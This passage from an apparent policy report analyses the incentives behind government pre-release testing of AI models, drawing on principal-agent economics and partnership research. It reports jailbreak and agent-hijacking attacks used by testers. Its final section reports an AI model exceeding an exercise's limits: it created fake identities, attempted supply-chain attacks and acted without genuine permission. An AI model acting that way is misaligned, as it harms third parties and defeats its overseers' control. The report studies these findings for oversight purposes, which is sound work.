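The developer in the example refuses the test, yet by May 2026 every major American frontier developer had agreed to take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. One explanation is that a long test need not cause a long delay. UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse while OpenAI was still working on them, starting in May 2025 and continuing through two launches, in July and August. If the government tests a model while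 the developer is still finishing it, the test may not delay release at all, and the developer in the example would then gain the full $150 million.

Taking part also doesn't commit a developer to 30 days, since no public text sets a minimum. A developer can sign an agreement, welcome tests that fit its schedule and give testers less time when a launch is urgent. It may also accept a loss on one test because it expects to deal with the same officials again. Participation by all the large developers is therefore weak evidence that any of them would accept a costly delay.

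### What reputation can reward

A developer can earn a good reputation only for behavior that outsiders can see. Customers can usually find out whether a developer has a testing agreement, but they rarely learn how long the testers had, which version they received, what they found or whether the developer fixed it.

In the example, suppose that each of the 30 days adds equally to the chance of finding the flaw. A one-day test would then have less than a 2% chance of finding it, and would save the developer only about $3 million in expected losses. But if customers hear only that "the government tested this model", the developer still gets the full $50 million in reputational benefit. After paying $10 million for the day's delay, it is about $43 million better off, so it has a strong reason to agree to a test but very little reason to want a thorough one. Society gains about $23 million from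 the one-day test, compared with $700 million from the full test.

Even an honest developer will tend to publicize good results. CAISI's praise for Fable 5's safeguards, for example, appeared in the post in which Anthropic announced the model's return. The praise may be deserved, but customers would learn more if CAISI published its results, good or bad, for every developer. Now that all the large American developers take part, a buyer can't use participation to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

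Outsiders can also misread what they do see. In September 2026, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model to UK AISI. In October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the British institute before release, but had since dropped the request. A customer who thought less of Anthropic after the September report might have been blaming it for doing what the US government had asked.

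Reputation works better as an incentive once a model is public. Thousands of people then try to break it, and the Amazon researchers needed only days to get around Fable 5's safeguards. A developer that expects this has good reason to find easily discovered flaws first, but less reason to worry about harm that is hard to trace. If a criminal uses an AI model to plan an attack and deletes the conversation, the victims may never learn which model it was, and the developer's reputation won't suffer.

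### How competitors raise the cost of waiting

A month's delay costs the developer more if a competitor launches during it. Some customers will sign contracts with the competitor and build their software around its model, and they may not come back when the delayed model is released. In the example, if a competitor's launch doubled the cost of delay to $20 million a day, the longest delay the developer would accept would fall from 15 days to 7.5.

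Competition can even prevent a test that two developers both want. Suppose both face the choice in the invented example. If both wait, each loses only $4 million a day, because customers have no newer model to switch to. If only one waits, it loses $10 million a day, and its competitor gains the extra $6 million.

If both companies wait for the 30-day test, each gains $150 million and pays $120 million, so each ends up $30 million ahead. If only one waits, the company that skips the test takes $180 million of business, and the one that waits ends up $150 million behind. Skipping the test is therefore better for each company whatever the other does, so neither waits, although each would prefer that both did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

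This gives a developer a selfish reason to want a rule that binds everyone. In its post on Fable 5, Anthropic calls for strong regulation "applied equally across frontier model developers". OpenAI has asked for mandatory pre-release testing by CAISI, and wrote in a later policy statement that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". In its blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI predicts that this prospect will "increase competitive pressures among developers and nations" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*).

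A common rule could also hurt competitors. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI's proposal probably reflects both real safety concerns and business interests, because compulsory reviews favor large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. OpenAI also seems to want a predictable limit on how long testing could delay its own releases. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, CAISI could not block a release under the proposal, and a developer could launch if CAISI missed a deadline.

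Competitors affect how much a delay protects the public, as well as how much the developer loses by waiting. Anthropic argued that the Amazon researchers' method revealed nothing dangerous because Kimi K2.7, a less capable Chinese model, could find the same vulnerabilities. When a competitor already offers a dangerous capability to anyone, delaying another model with the same capability protects very few people. This argument is sound when the two models do have the same capability, but a developer in a hurry will be tempted to conclude that they do. An outside tester that has examined both models is in a better position to judge.

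A developer in a race can also release sooner by giving up something other than safety. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company set its filters to block more than necessary so that it could release Fable 5 "both safely and quickly". The filters stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Customers got the model sooner, but it refused some harmless requests. An early release with overly strict filters may be better for the public than one with weak filters.

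### Wouldn't a disaster ruin the developer too?

A developer whose model caused a catastrophe could lose its customers, face enormous lawsuits and perhaps go bankrupt, so one could argue that its managers already have enough reason to be careful. This argument has some merit. Managers and founders have much of their wealth and their life's work tied up in one company, so they may fear ruin far more than they would if they simply averaged gains and losses. If the managers in the example treated a $4 billion loss as seriously as a $10 billion one, they would be indifferent between waiting and launching.

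But a company can't lose more than it has. Its incentive to test therefore stops growing once the possible harm is large enough to bankrupt it, even though the public's interest in testing keeps growing. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested, but victims generally can't pursue the shareholders' personal wealth for the rest. Suppose that the developer in the example is worth exactly $4 billion, so that the flaw would bankrupt it. If the total harm were $400 billion instead of $40 billion, the test would be worth ten times as much to society, or $10 billion. It would still be worth only $150 million to the developer, which would lose the same $4 billion either way.

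Google and Microsoft could pay for a disaster that would bankrupt a smaller developer many times over, so limited liability weakens their incentives less. Even they would pay only if victims could trace the harm to a particular model and win in court, and a criminal who misused the model would share the blame. A developer might also point out that a government institute had tested the model, which a jury or a newspaper reader may mistake for a certificate of safety. If being tested reduces a developer's blame for flaws that the testers miss, the developer will be more willing to be tested and less worried about whether the testing is thorough.

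Fear of ruin can make a developer hurry a release as well as delay it. A developer that falls behind its competitors may also run out of money, and its managers may think this much more likely than a catastrophe. A manager who sees a 2.5% chance of disaster if the company launches early, and a 20% chance of losing its largest customers if it waits, could launch early to save the company.

Companies in the same industry can also suffer for one another's mistakes. After the government restricted Anthropic's models, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 under pressure from the administration, at first offering only a preview to government-approved partners (Fortune, 2026).

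Suppose that five developers like the one in the example share the blame for any disaster, so that a disaster at one would cost each of them $4 billion. If one developer takes the test, the chance of a disaster somewhere in the industry falls by about two percentage points, from 22.6% to 20.6%. The test then saves that developer about $81 million in expected losses, instead of $100 million, because a disaster at a competitor might cost it the $4 billion anyway. It also saves each of the other four about $81 million, though they pay nothing for the test.

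Together, the five developers gain about $407 million from a test that costs $300 million, so the industry as a whole would want the test, although no single developer would choose to pay for it. This may be one reason that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a common scale for rating the severity of methods that bypass a model's safeguards. A shared standard could keep a minor flaw at one company from turning into a crisis for the whole industry.

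### When the tests cover only some of the risks

In the example, the model has only one possible flaw, and the testers are looking for it. A real developer has to guard against many dangers with limited staff, and the testers examine only some of those dangers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out what happens when one party can measure and reward only part of another's work.

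One of their examples is a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The owner wants the job finished on time, which is easy to check, and done carefully, which is hard to check. For a fixed fee, the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work and will divide it between speed and care as the owner asks. If the owner adds a bonus for finishing on time, an hour spent on speed earns extra money, while an hour spent on care is just as tiring and earns nothing more, so the contractor puts every hour into speed. In the model, a job done without any care is worthless, so the owner would have done better to offer no bonus. This holds even if the contractor doesn't mind uncertain pay.

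The result is less extreme when the contractor gives up only some of the careful work. If the owner can measure speed exactly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward reduces to:

**best reward = value of the measured work − (value of the unmeasured work × amount of it displaced)**

Suppose an extra hour of work on defenses against hacking is worth $1,000 to the public but takes 15 minutes away from work on a danger that nobody tests, which is worth $3,000 an hour. The best reward for that hour of defense work is $1,000 minus $750, or $250. If it took away 30 minutes instead, the best reward would be minus $500, and any positive reward would do harm. But if the two kinds of work help each other, so that more of one leads to more of the other, the reward should be larger than $1,000.

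Holmstrom and Milgrom also discuss the dispute over tying teachers' pay to students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure. The paper mentions a South Carolina teacher who gave her students the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her performance rating. A developer that trained a model on the government's test questions would be doing much the same thing.

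AI developers stand to gain a good report, a smooth launch and fewer problems with officials. The threshold in the June 2026 executive order concerns hacking alone, so a developer that wants to satisfy it has a reason to move people from other safety work to cybersecurity. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic transferred staff from various teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against cyber misuse. The company doesn't say what those people had been doing. The public probably gained if they came from product development, but the gain is less clear if they came from work on a danger that no government tests for.

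The change to Fable 5's filters shows a similar tradeoff within one product. After the government objected to the Amazon researchers' method, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks it in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Officials were watching the blocked attacks, and nobody was testing for how often programmers' legitimate requests failed.

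There is also evidence that work on one danger can help protect against others. OpenAI says it built safeguards for its AI agents using lessons from its defenses against biological misuse. When government testers found one especially effective way around Anthropic's filters, the company redesigned the whole system to deal with that class of attack. In cases like these, a narrow test can improve protection against dangers the testers never examined.

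The theory also fits AI developers imperfectly. The homeowner in Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper can drop the bonus and pay a fixed fee, but a government can't remove the market's reward for launching quickly. If officials stopped testing for hacking, a developer might move the staff who worked on it to its next product rather than to neglected dangers. The paper's other remedy is to restrict the activity that competes for the worker's attention, which here might mean limiting how quickly a developer can launch.

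It is unclear whether testing has drawn effort away from other dangers. Figures on how many people each developer assigned to tested and untested risks, before and after signing its agreement, would help greatly in answering this, but the developers' accounts of their work with the institutes don't include them.

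## Do shared goals make public–private partnerships succeed?

Shared goals help a public–private partnership, but there is little evidence that they can sustain it when one partner can get what it wants alone. Research on social services, prisons and local environmental disputes suggests that partners are more likely to keep difficult promises when they need each other and expect to continue working together. The government needs an AI developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, but the developer can release the model without a government test. A testing agreement is therefore fragile even if both sides want safe models.

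### The case for trusting a partner

Management researchers developed stewardship theory around 1990 to describe company executives whose aims match their shareholders'. They were responding to agency theory, the body of work on the principal–agent problem, which assumes that executives will put their own interests first unless someone checks them. *The Curse of Accountability*, an article on employment services, explains how stewardship theory applies to government contracts. Under this theory, providers are "stewards" who care about the work itself and value cooperation above their own advantage, so a government gets better service by giving them freedom than by trying to control them.

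On this view, strict controls can do harm. Poppo and Zenger (2002), in *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, describe a common belief among researchers that formal contracts undermine trust and so encourage the selfish behavior they are meant to prevent. Anthropic gave government testers a list of known weaknesses in its safeguards, though no public text obliges it to do so. If an agreement listed every item a developer had to supply, the developer's lawyers might let it supply only those items.

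Lawther argues that an ordinary relationship between contractor and customer is adequate for routine services, but that governments should move toward partnership as a service becomes more complex and the best way to provide it less certain. Testing a new kind of AI model is far from routine, so this argument favors partnership.

There is some evidence that trust of this kind develops. For *Agents or stewards*, Van Slyke (2007) interviewed public and nonprofit managers involved in social-service contracts in New York State. Over time, their dealings moved away from the pattern agency theory predicts and toward stewardship, though less than the theories would suggest. Van Slyke attributes this partly to the type of service, weak competition and limited management capacity. Those conditions make the trust harder to interpret, because a public manager with few staff to monitor a provider and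 no alternative provider may have little choice but to trust it.

Marvel and Marvel (2008), in *Government-to-Government Contracting*, surveyed city and county managers in Ohio and found that they monitored a service less intensively when another public body provided it than when a private provider did. This fits stewardship theory, but some of their other results do not. Light monitoring also shows only that the managers trusted their partners, who may not have deserved that trust. An AI developer would presumably count as a private provider, the kind the Ohio managers watched more closely.

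Stewardship theory also doesn't settle whose interests a developer's managers would serve as stewards. Researchers developed it to describe executives and shareholders of the same company. Managers' loyalty to their company doesn't bring its interests closer to the public's. An AI executive who cares nothing for personal gain may still launch a model early, sincerely believing that this is best for the company's employees, investors and customers.

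Even people in the same organization can see its affairs differently. In *Revisiting Agency and Stewardship Theories*, Bernstein, Buse and Bilimoria compared the views of chief executives and board chairs at 474 nonprofit organizations on subjects such as the board's performance and meetings. The two groups differed by more than chance would easily explain, and the researchers took this as support for agency theory. The evidence is mild, since people can disagree about how well a board works without pursuing different goals.

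### What happens when one side can act alone

In collaborative governance, public agencies bring outside groups into a formal forum, where they try to agree on a public policy or how to carry it out. Ansell and Gash reviewed 137 cases in *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice*, many of them American and many about natural resources such as rivers and forests.

Research has found that successful collaborations tend to develop in a cycle. People meet face to face and achieve a small success, which makes them trust each other more and commit to something harder. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day, and a success like that could make both sides more willing to share information next time.

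Trust did not determine whether a collaboration worked. Ansell and Gash note that groups with deep trust and shared values may fail to collaborate because each finds it easier to pursue its goals alone. Bitter opponents sometimes cooperate because they need each other to make progress. In a Nevada dispute over a tortoise, successful collaboration followed a court's refusal to overturn the animal's emergency listing as an endangered species. The ruling meant that opponents of the listing could no longer hope to win in court.

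A developer can launch a model without working with government testers. If a test is quick, the developer may prefer to cooperate, but if it could delay the launch, going ahead without the testers becomes more attractive just when the government most needs the developer's help. Ansell and Gash add that the threat of regulation or a lawsuit can give a reluctant group a reason to take part. Anthropic, for example, offered the government more help with testing after the export controls of June 2026. Its goals had probably changed little in those weeks, but it had learned what the government was prepared to do.

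The 137 cases are a limited guide to AI testing for two reasons. First, very few of the studies measured whether the resulting policies worked. Most assessed whether people negotiated in good faith, reached agreement and were satisfied with the process. A developer and a testing institute could be satisfied with a partnership even if its tests were too shallow to find anything. Second, the groups in these cases took part directly in the decision, whereas CAISI and UK AISI have no vote on whether a developer releases its model. Most testing agreements would therefore not count as collaborative governance by Ansell and Gash's definition.

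### How a contractor can lower quality without breaking its contract

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) makes a more pessimistic argument about when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a private firm to do so. In its basic model, the government wants what is best for society and the contractor wants to make money.

The two sides sign an incomplete contract that describes a basic service and sets a price. Hart gives the example of a power plant that buys coal from the mine next to it. Their contract can fix the quantity, quality and price of coal for many years, but it can't cover every later event. When something unforeseen happens, whoever owns the facility has the power to decide what to do, which economists call "residual control rights".

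The manager of the service can put effort into cutting costs, which usually lowers quality, or into improving quality. In symbols:

**benefit to society = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)**

**cost of the service = C₀ − c(e)**

B₀ and C₀ are the benefit and cost of the basic service. The manager puts effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but reduces quality by b(e). The manager also puts effort i into improving quality, which adds β(i) after subtracting the cost of the improvement. The government and the manager can both see these amounts, but neither can prove them to a court, so the contract can't depend on them.

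A private contractor can introduce a cost cut without asking anyone, and it keeps the whole saving. If it wants to be paid for an improvement, it has to negotiate with the government, and the model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally. If we measure effort in dollars, the two calculations are:

**what society wants to maximize: c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i**

**what the contractor maximizes: c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i**

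The contractor ignores the damage to quality, b(e), because the government and the public bear all of it. It therefore puts too much effort into cutting costs. It also puts too little into improving quality, because it receives only half of the gain.

For example, suppose a private prison could save $100,000 by hiring less experienced guards. Working out the change would take effort worth $50,000, and the prison would become more dangerous, at a cost to society of $80,000. The contractor would go ahead because it would gain $50,000 after accounting for its effort. Society as a whole would be $30,000 worse off, because the effort and the added danger would cost $130,000 in total.

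A manager employed by the government would need permission for the same change and would bargain over the net gain of $20,000. The manager would get at most half, or $10,000, and wouldn't bother. But public managers also pass up good ideas. If an improvement is worth $100,000 and takes $40,000 of effort, a private contractor gets $50,000 and makes it. If the government could carry out half of the idea without the manager who thought of it, the manager could bargain only over the other half and would get $25,000, too little to justify the effort.

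In the model, private provision always costs less than public provision, but its quality can be better or worse. The case for keeping a service public is strongest when cutting costs does a lot of damage to quality and there is little room to improve it.

#### The evidence from prisons

Hart and colleagues thought that prisons fitted this description fairly well. Private prisons cost perhaps 10% less per prisoner, mostly because their guards earned less. The American Correctional Association, which accredits prisons, set precise standards for some aspects of quality, such as the number of meals and their calories. But its standard on physical force mostly listed broad justifications, such as self-defense and preventing escapes, and allowed force only as a last resort. Its standards also included little about the quality of the guards.

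Tennessee compared one private prison with two public ones over fifteen months. The private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, against 21 and 51 at the public prisons, and 30 uses of force, against 4 and 6. The state still judged all three prisons to be of very high quality and played down the differences because the prisons may have recorded incidents differently. In a separate survey of three women's prisons in New Mexico, the private one did better. Hart and colleagues acknowledged that there was no systematic evidence on quality, and these comparisons are far too small to show whether private or public prisons are better.

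A detention center in New Jersey shows how a contractor can also frustrate oversight. A company called ESMOR won the contract to run the center for the US Immigration and Naturalization Service by bidding well below a competitor. It hired former warehouse guards, which the contract turned out to allow, and gave them less training than the contract required. When the detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

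Government officials worked inside the center, but ESMOR had told its guards not to share information with them. The company had also encouraged the immigration service to reassign an official who complained about the center several months before the riot. The immigration service's own report describes this conduct and makes clear that the service had not done all it could to enforce the contract.

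### Why depth of access is hard to put in a contract

In a testing agreement, the developer owns the model and decides whatever the agreement leaves open. The British memorandum with Google DeepMind provides for "priority technical access", which a developer could provide in many ways. It could supply a helpful-only version but limit how many questions the testers can ask each hour. It could leave out the software tools that customers will later connect to the model. It could give the testers a contact who is busy preparing the launch and takes three days to answer an email.

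Each of these choices saves the developer staff time or computing power, or reduces the risk of a leak, and none clearly breaks a promise to provide access. But the testers learn less, and other people bear most of the harm from any flaw the testers miss. Even a manager acting in good faith will naturally neglect tasks nobody has specified when busy preparing for a launch.

The problem is worse than in the prison model in two ways. Hart and colleagues assume that the government can see quality fall, even if it can't prove it in court, but a tester who finds nothing may not know whether the model is safe or the access was too limited. The prison contractor can also negotiate a higher price for better service, while a developer usually receives no payment for testing. A developer that spent $5 million on a secure way for testers to fine-tune its model would recover the money only if the tests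 found flaws it wanted to fix, or if customers or officials rewarded it.

Hart and colleagues also assume that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the savings, although they say the opposite case would be easy to analyze. Limiting a test could easily violate this assumption. In the earlier cost-of-delay example, the developer saved $150 million by refusing a test, and society lost $700 million.

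Developers have a better reason to maintain quality than the prison contractor in Hart and colleagues' model, because they want to find some of the same flaws as the government. An agreement can also specify part of what the testers need. Hart and colleagues favor private companies for making weapons because a contract can set precise performance requirements, such as range or accuracy. An agreement can similarly specify the number of days and the version of the model, but an engineer's helpfulness is harder to specify, like a prison guard's judgment.

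Testers' needs also change from one model to the next. Hart and colleagues argue that if a private company ran foreign policy under contract, the government would have to renegotiate, and probably pay, whenever it changed its policy toward another country. Similarly, a testing institute that discovers a new danger has to ask the developer for whatever it needs to examine that danger. The usual remedy in Hart and colleagues' economic model is for the government to own the facility. CAISI and UK AISI are government bodies, so the government already does the testing, but the developer still owns the AI model.

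### When would a developer keep a promise that no court enforces?

Contractors often do more than their contracts require because they want to keep working with the same customer. A relational contract is an understanding that both sides keep because they value such future dealings. Ansell and Gash similarly expect partners to be less tempted to manipulate each other when they depend on continuing cooperation. In the simplest case, a developer keeps a promise if:

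**δ/(1 − δ) × S ≥ G**

G is what the developer would gain by breaking the promise now. S is what continued cooperation is worth to the developer at each future release, minus what it normally gives up to cooperate. δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the developer puts on the next release compared with this one.

The left side of the condition is the total value today of all future cooperation. Cooperation at the next release is worth δ × S today, at the one after that it is worth δ² × S, and so on. If δ is 0.8, the weights on S are 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on, which add up to 4.

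Suppose a developer has promised to wait for the 30-day test in the cost-of-delay example. Waiting would leave it $150 million worse off, so G is $150 million. Let S be $20 million, an invented figure. If δ is 0.8, future cooperation is worth 4 × $20 million, or $80 million, and the developer breaks its promise. If δ is 0.9, future cooperation is worth 9 × $20 million, or $180 million, and the developer keeps its promise. The break-even value of δ is about 0.88.

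The developer in the example would accept a delay of up to 15 days even if it didn't care about future cooperation, and each further day costs it $10 million. With δ at 0.8, it would accept eight more days, or 23 in total, and with δ at 0.9 it would accept 33 days in total.

#### What weakens the promise

δ depends on both the developer's patience and the chance that the partnership will still exist at the next release. If patience alone gives a δ of 0.95, future cooperation is worth $380 million to the developer, which is enough for it to keep its promise. If there is also a one-in-ten chance before each release that the partnership ends, δ falls to 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. Future cooperation is then worth about $118 million, which is too little for the developer to keep its promise.

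Developers have less reason to make sacrifices for a long relationship with a government that frequently changes its policy. Washington's reported reversal over sharing unreleased models with the British institute gives them reason to worry about this.

The government also has to notice when a developer breaks a promise. If testers have only a 50% chance of discovering that they received limited access, the expected loss for the developer with a δ of 0.9 falls from $180 million to $90 million, which is again too little to make it keep the promise. A relational contract can protect a delivery date fairly well because a missed date is obvious, but it protects depth of access less because that is much harder to observe.

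A developer may also break its promise when a launch matters most. If a competitor's launch doubled the cost of delay to $20 million a day, G would rise from $150 million to $450 million, far more than the $180 million that future cooperation is worth at a δ of 0.9. Officials could therefore learn little from several successful tests at quiet times about what the developer would do in a race. The condition also depends on the government being willing to end the cooperation after a broken promise. The government would then lose its early look at the next model, so a developer might expect it to forgive a breach.

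#### How much would the developer have to care?

The same example can include shared goals. The flaw would cost the developer $4 billion and other people $36 billion. The test would remove a 2.5% chance of this, saving other people $900 million on average. The developer would willingly accept the $150 million net cost of waiting if it treated each dollar of harm to other people as a loss of about 17 cents to itself.

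A developer that took safety seriously might well care that much. If it also expected $80 million from future cooperation, it would need to count each dollar of harm to others as only 8 cents. But if a competitor's launch doubled the cost of delay, and the developer ignored future cooperation, it would have to count each dollar of harm as 50 cents. Shared goals could therefore be enough for an ordinary release but not under competitive pressure, even if the managers' beliefs stayed the same. Nobody has measured how much weight any developer puts on harm to others, and it can't be inferred from a company's public statements.

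### Do written terms drive out trust?

Poppo and Zenger concluded from survey data on deals for information services that formal contracts and trust support each other. Managers who wrote more customized contracts also tended to rely more on trust and cooperation, and the combination was linked to better results. This suggests that governments may not have to choose between the two.

A survey can't easily show which came first. Competent managers may write good contracts, build good relationships and get good results, even if the contracts contribute little. *Are Contracts a Substitute for Supplier Relationship Management?* quotes a conclusion, apparently from the same study, that calls for research on how contracts and trust interact over the life of a relationship, and for more precise measures of what the contracts contain. Some later research on outsourcing also finds that detailed contracts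 and trust support each other, while other research finds that trust replaces particular clauses, such as those that set goals.

The survey covered commercial customers, who pay their suppliers, so it doesn't show that adding terms to an unpaid testing agreement would improve the tests. But added terms might plausibly help by preventing misunderstandings about what was promised. If an agreement promises only "early" access and a model arrives four days before launch, the testers may feel cheated while the developer feels it has been generous. If the agreement specifies 20 working days, both sides can see whether the developer has kept its word, and they can save their goodwill for matters that are hard to write down.

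A precise term can also lead people to concentrate on meeting it and neglect other work, as the speed bonus did in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of the building contractor. A developer that had to provide 20 days might focus on the deadline and give little thought to whether its engineers were helping the testers.

### How much do roads and hospitals resemble a model test?

Governments also use partnerships to build roads and run hospitals. Studies of these projects often examine whether the private firm was cheaper, finished on time, or actually bore the risk of going over budget. The results give little evidence of whether the partners shared goals. A tunnel can open two years late because the ground was softer than the engineers expected, even if the partners agreed completely about what they wanted.

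The prison figures have the same limitation. They compare costs, injuries and uses of force, but nobody measured whether the contractors shared the government's aims. Van Slyke's interviews and Ansell and Gash's review of collaborations deal more directly with trust and shared goals, but they mostly describe the relationships and include little evidence about the results for the public.

The comparison below is a rough one, because terms vary between projects.

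| | Road | Hospital | Private prison | Pre-release model test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the government offers | Payment, or the right to collect tolls | Payment for care | Payment for each prisoner per day | Testers' time and expertise |
| How well a contract can specify quality | Fairly well, for example the surface and the opening date | Partly | Well for meals, poorly for the use of force | Well for dates and model versions, poorly for candor |
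| Who notices poor quality | Drivers and engineers | Patients often can't tell | Prisoners and on-site officials | Possibly nobody before release |
| Whether the government can go elsewhere | Usually, until it signs the contract | Sometimes | With difficulty once the prison is open | No, because only the developer has the model |

Of these, a road is the least like a model test, because an engineer can measure the road's surface and the government can withhold payment until the firm repairs it. Hospital care is closer, because outsiders often can't tell whether the provider has done enough. Hart and colleagues argue that competition works less well for hospitals than for schools because patients who don't recognize poor care won't leave.

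Competition can still discipline some contractors, because a government that is unhappy with one firm can hire another. But even in ordinary social services, many local markets have no real competition, as Van Slyke points out in *The Mythology of Privatization in Contracting for Social Services*. The government has even less leverage over the developer of an unreleased model, because rival developers can only offer access to their own models.

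## What has government testing changed in practice?

Government testing has led developers to repair their safeguards and, in one case, to redesign them. There is much less evidence that it has changed whether or when developers release their models. In the best-documented cases, the developer could make the repair without giving up a launch.

### Repairs that didn't threaten a launch

CAISI's best-known finding is a pair of security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a customer's behalf. Early access to the product helped CAISI's testers understand how it worked, but they found the flaws by attacking the version that OpenAI had already released in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the flaws let an attacker take over the agent's computer and, in some circumstances, could have let the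 attacker impersonate the customer on other websites where the customer had logged in.

The testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking an AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI credits the discovery to a team that knew both conventional hacking and AI.

OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day. It had strong reasons to act quickly, because the product was already on the market and its customers were exposed, and the repair did not delay a launch. The episode is good evidence that government testers can find flaws that a capable developer has missed, but it does not show what OpenAI would do if a repair might delay a launch.

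UK AISI's work on OpenAI's defenses against biological misuse took place closer to a launch, since it continued through two releases in the summer of 2025. To prevent this misuse, OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, uses a fast filter to pick out conversations about biology, and has a second AI model, the monitor, decide whether each answer is safe to show. It also bans customers who keep asking for dangerous help.

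The testers received unreleased prototypes of these defenses and OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse. They could read the monitor's reasoning, which helped them see why it had let something through. OpenAI switched off some layers so that the testers could examine others separately, as well as the bans that would have interrupted their work. The two teams met about once a week. After each round of attacks, OpenAI strengthened the defenses and UK AISI tried again.

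Government testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's safeguards on many different dangerous requests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that over four rounds they found seven that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI had patched all seven when it published the card on July 17. It still planned to send the updated system back for more testing, so the testers may not have checked the final repairs before customers got the product.

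By September, OpenAI had dealt with more than a dozen detailed reports from UK AISI. Some led OpenAI to change the product's software, some to change how it enforced its rules, and others to train the filters further. Several flaws were in how OpenAI had set up the product, which let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation, so testing the model alone would have missed them.

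OpenAI might have found some of these problems without the government's help. Sixteen specialists with doctorates relevant to biosafety also attacked ChatGPT Agent before its release. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, spent 40 hours on the product and found three attacks that defeated some but not all of the defenses. These results aren't directly comparable with UK AISI's, because the institute had deeper access and started on an earlier system. But UK AISI probably contributed something new, since it found seven universal jailbreaks even though many other skilled people were attacking the same product.

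According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the full set of defenses became substantially stronger over these months. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary customer before they found one. This is a qualitative judgment, and neither organization published a measure of how much harder attacks had become.

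The two institutes also attacked several versions of Anthropic's classifiers before the releases of Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and continued afterwards. Anthropic showed them the classifiers' scores for each attempt. With the scores, testers can tell whether a change has brought an attack closer to success, whereas a criminal usually learns only whether the attack worked.

The testers also built software that automatically improves attacks, and used it to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it described the work in September 2025. It didn't say how long any repair had taken or which repairs it had finished before a launch.

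These cases are the best evidence that shared goals can make a testing partnership productive. Both companies repeatedly gave the testers far more than the minimum that "access" could mean. Both expected to benefit from the fixes, and neither described having to choose between making a fix and releasing on schedule.

### Did testing keep Claude Mythos Preview from the public?

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and never put it on general sale. It offered the model to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities".

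The UK AI Security Institute used pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview to test whether the model would sabotage AI safety research when asked to help with it. The institute published separate results on hacking on April 13. Mythos Preview was the first AI system to complete the institute's simulated cyberattack, according to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026). The model also succeeded in almost three quarters of its attempts at tasks that no model could complete before April 2025.

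The institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, a limit that *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* (Quinn) emphasized. In May, it reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed one of the institute's two simulated networks in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

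These results support Anthropic's caution but don't explain it. Anthropic said it held the model back because of its capabilities, which its own staff had also measured. UK AISI may have shared its findings privately before publishing them, and they may have influenced the decision. Even so, a developer that holds back a model on its own judgment might not do so when a government institute is worried and its own managers are not.

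UK AISI's tests also gave governments and network operators a second opinion from an organization with nothing to sell. This was useful because a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising how powerful it is.

### A troubling result before the launch of GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on September 3, 2026, and this time found a serious problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarizes the results.

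UK AISI based its test on recent cases in which AI models had attacked real open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect and offer to improve. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker gets malicious code accepted into such a project, and it can then spread to everyone who installs the software. UK AISI gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so the attacks harmed nobody.

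Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Its actions included creating fake identities and making legitimate contributions to a project to build trust before trying to get malicious code accepted. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the rate fell by a factor of 30, to 2 of 500 runs (0.4%), so clearer instructions are an easy precaution for anyone using the model.

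Vague instructions were only part of the problem. In a group of runs likely to produce the behavior, Astra considered the limits of the exercise in its written reasoning every time but still often exceeded them. It frequently asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

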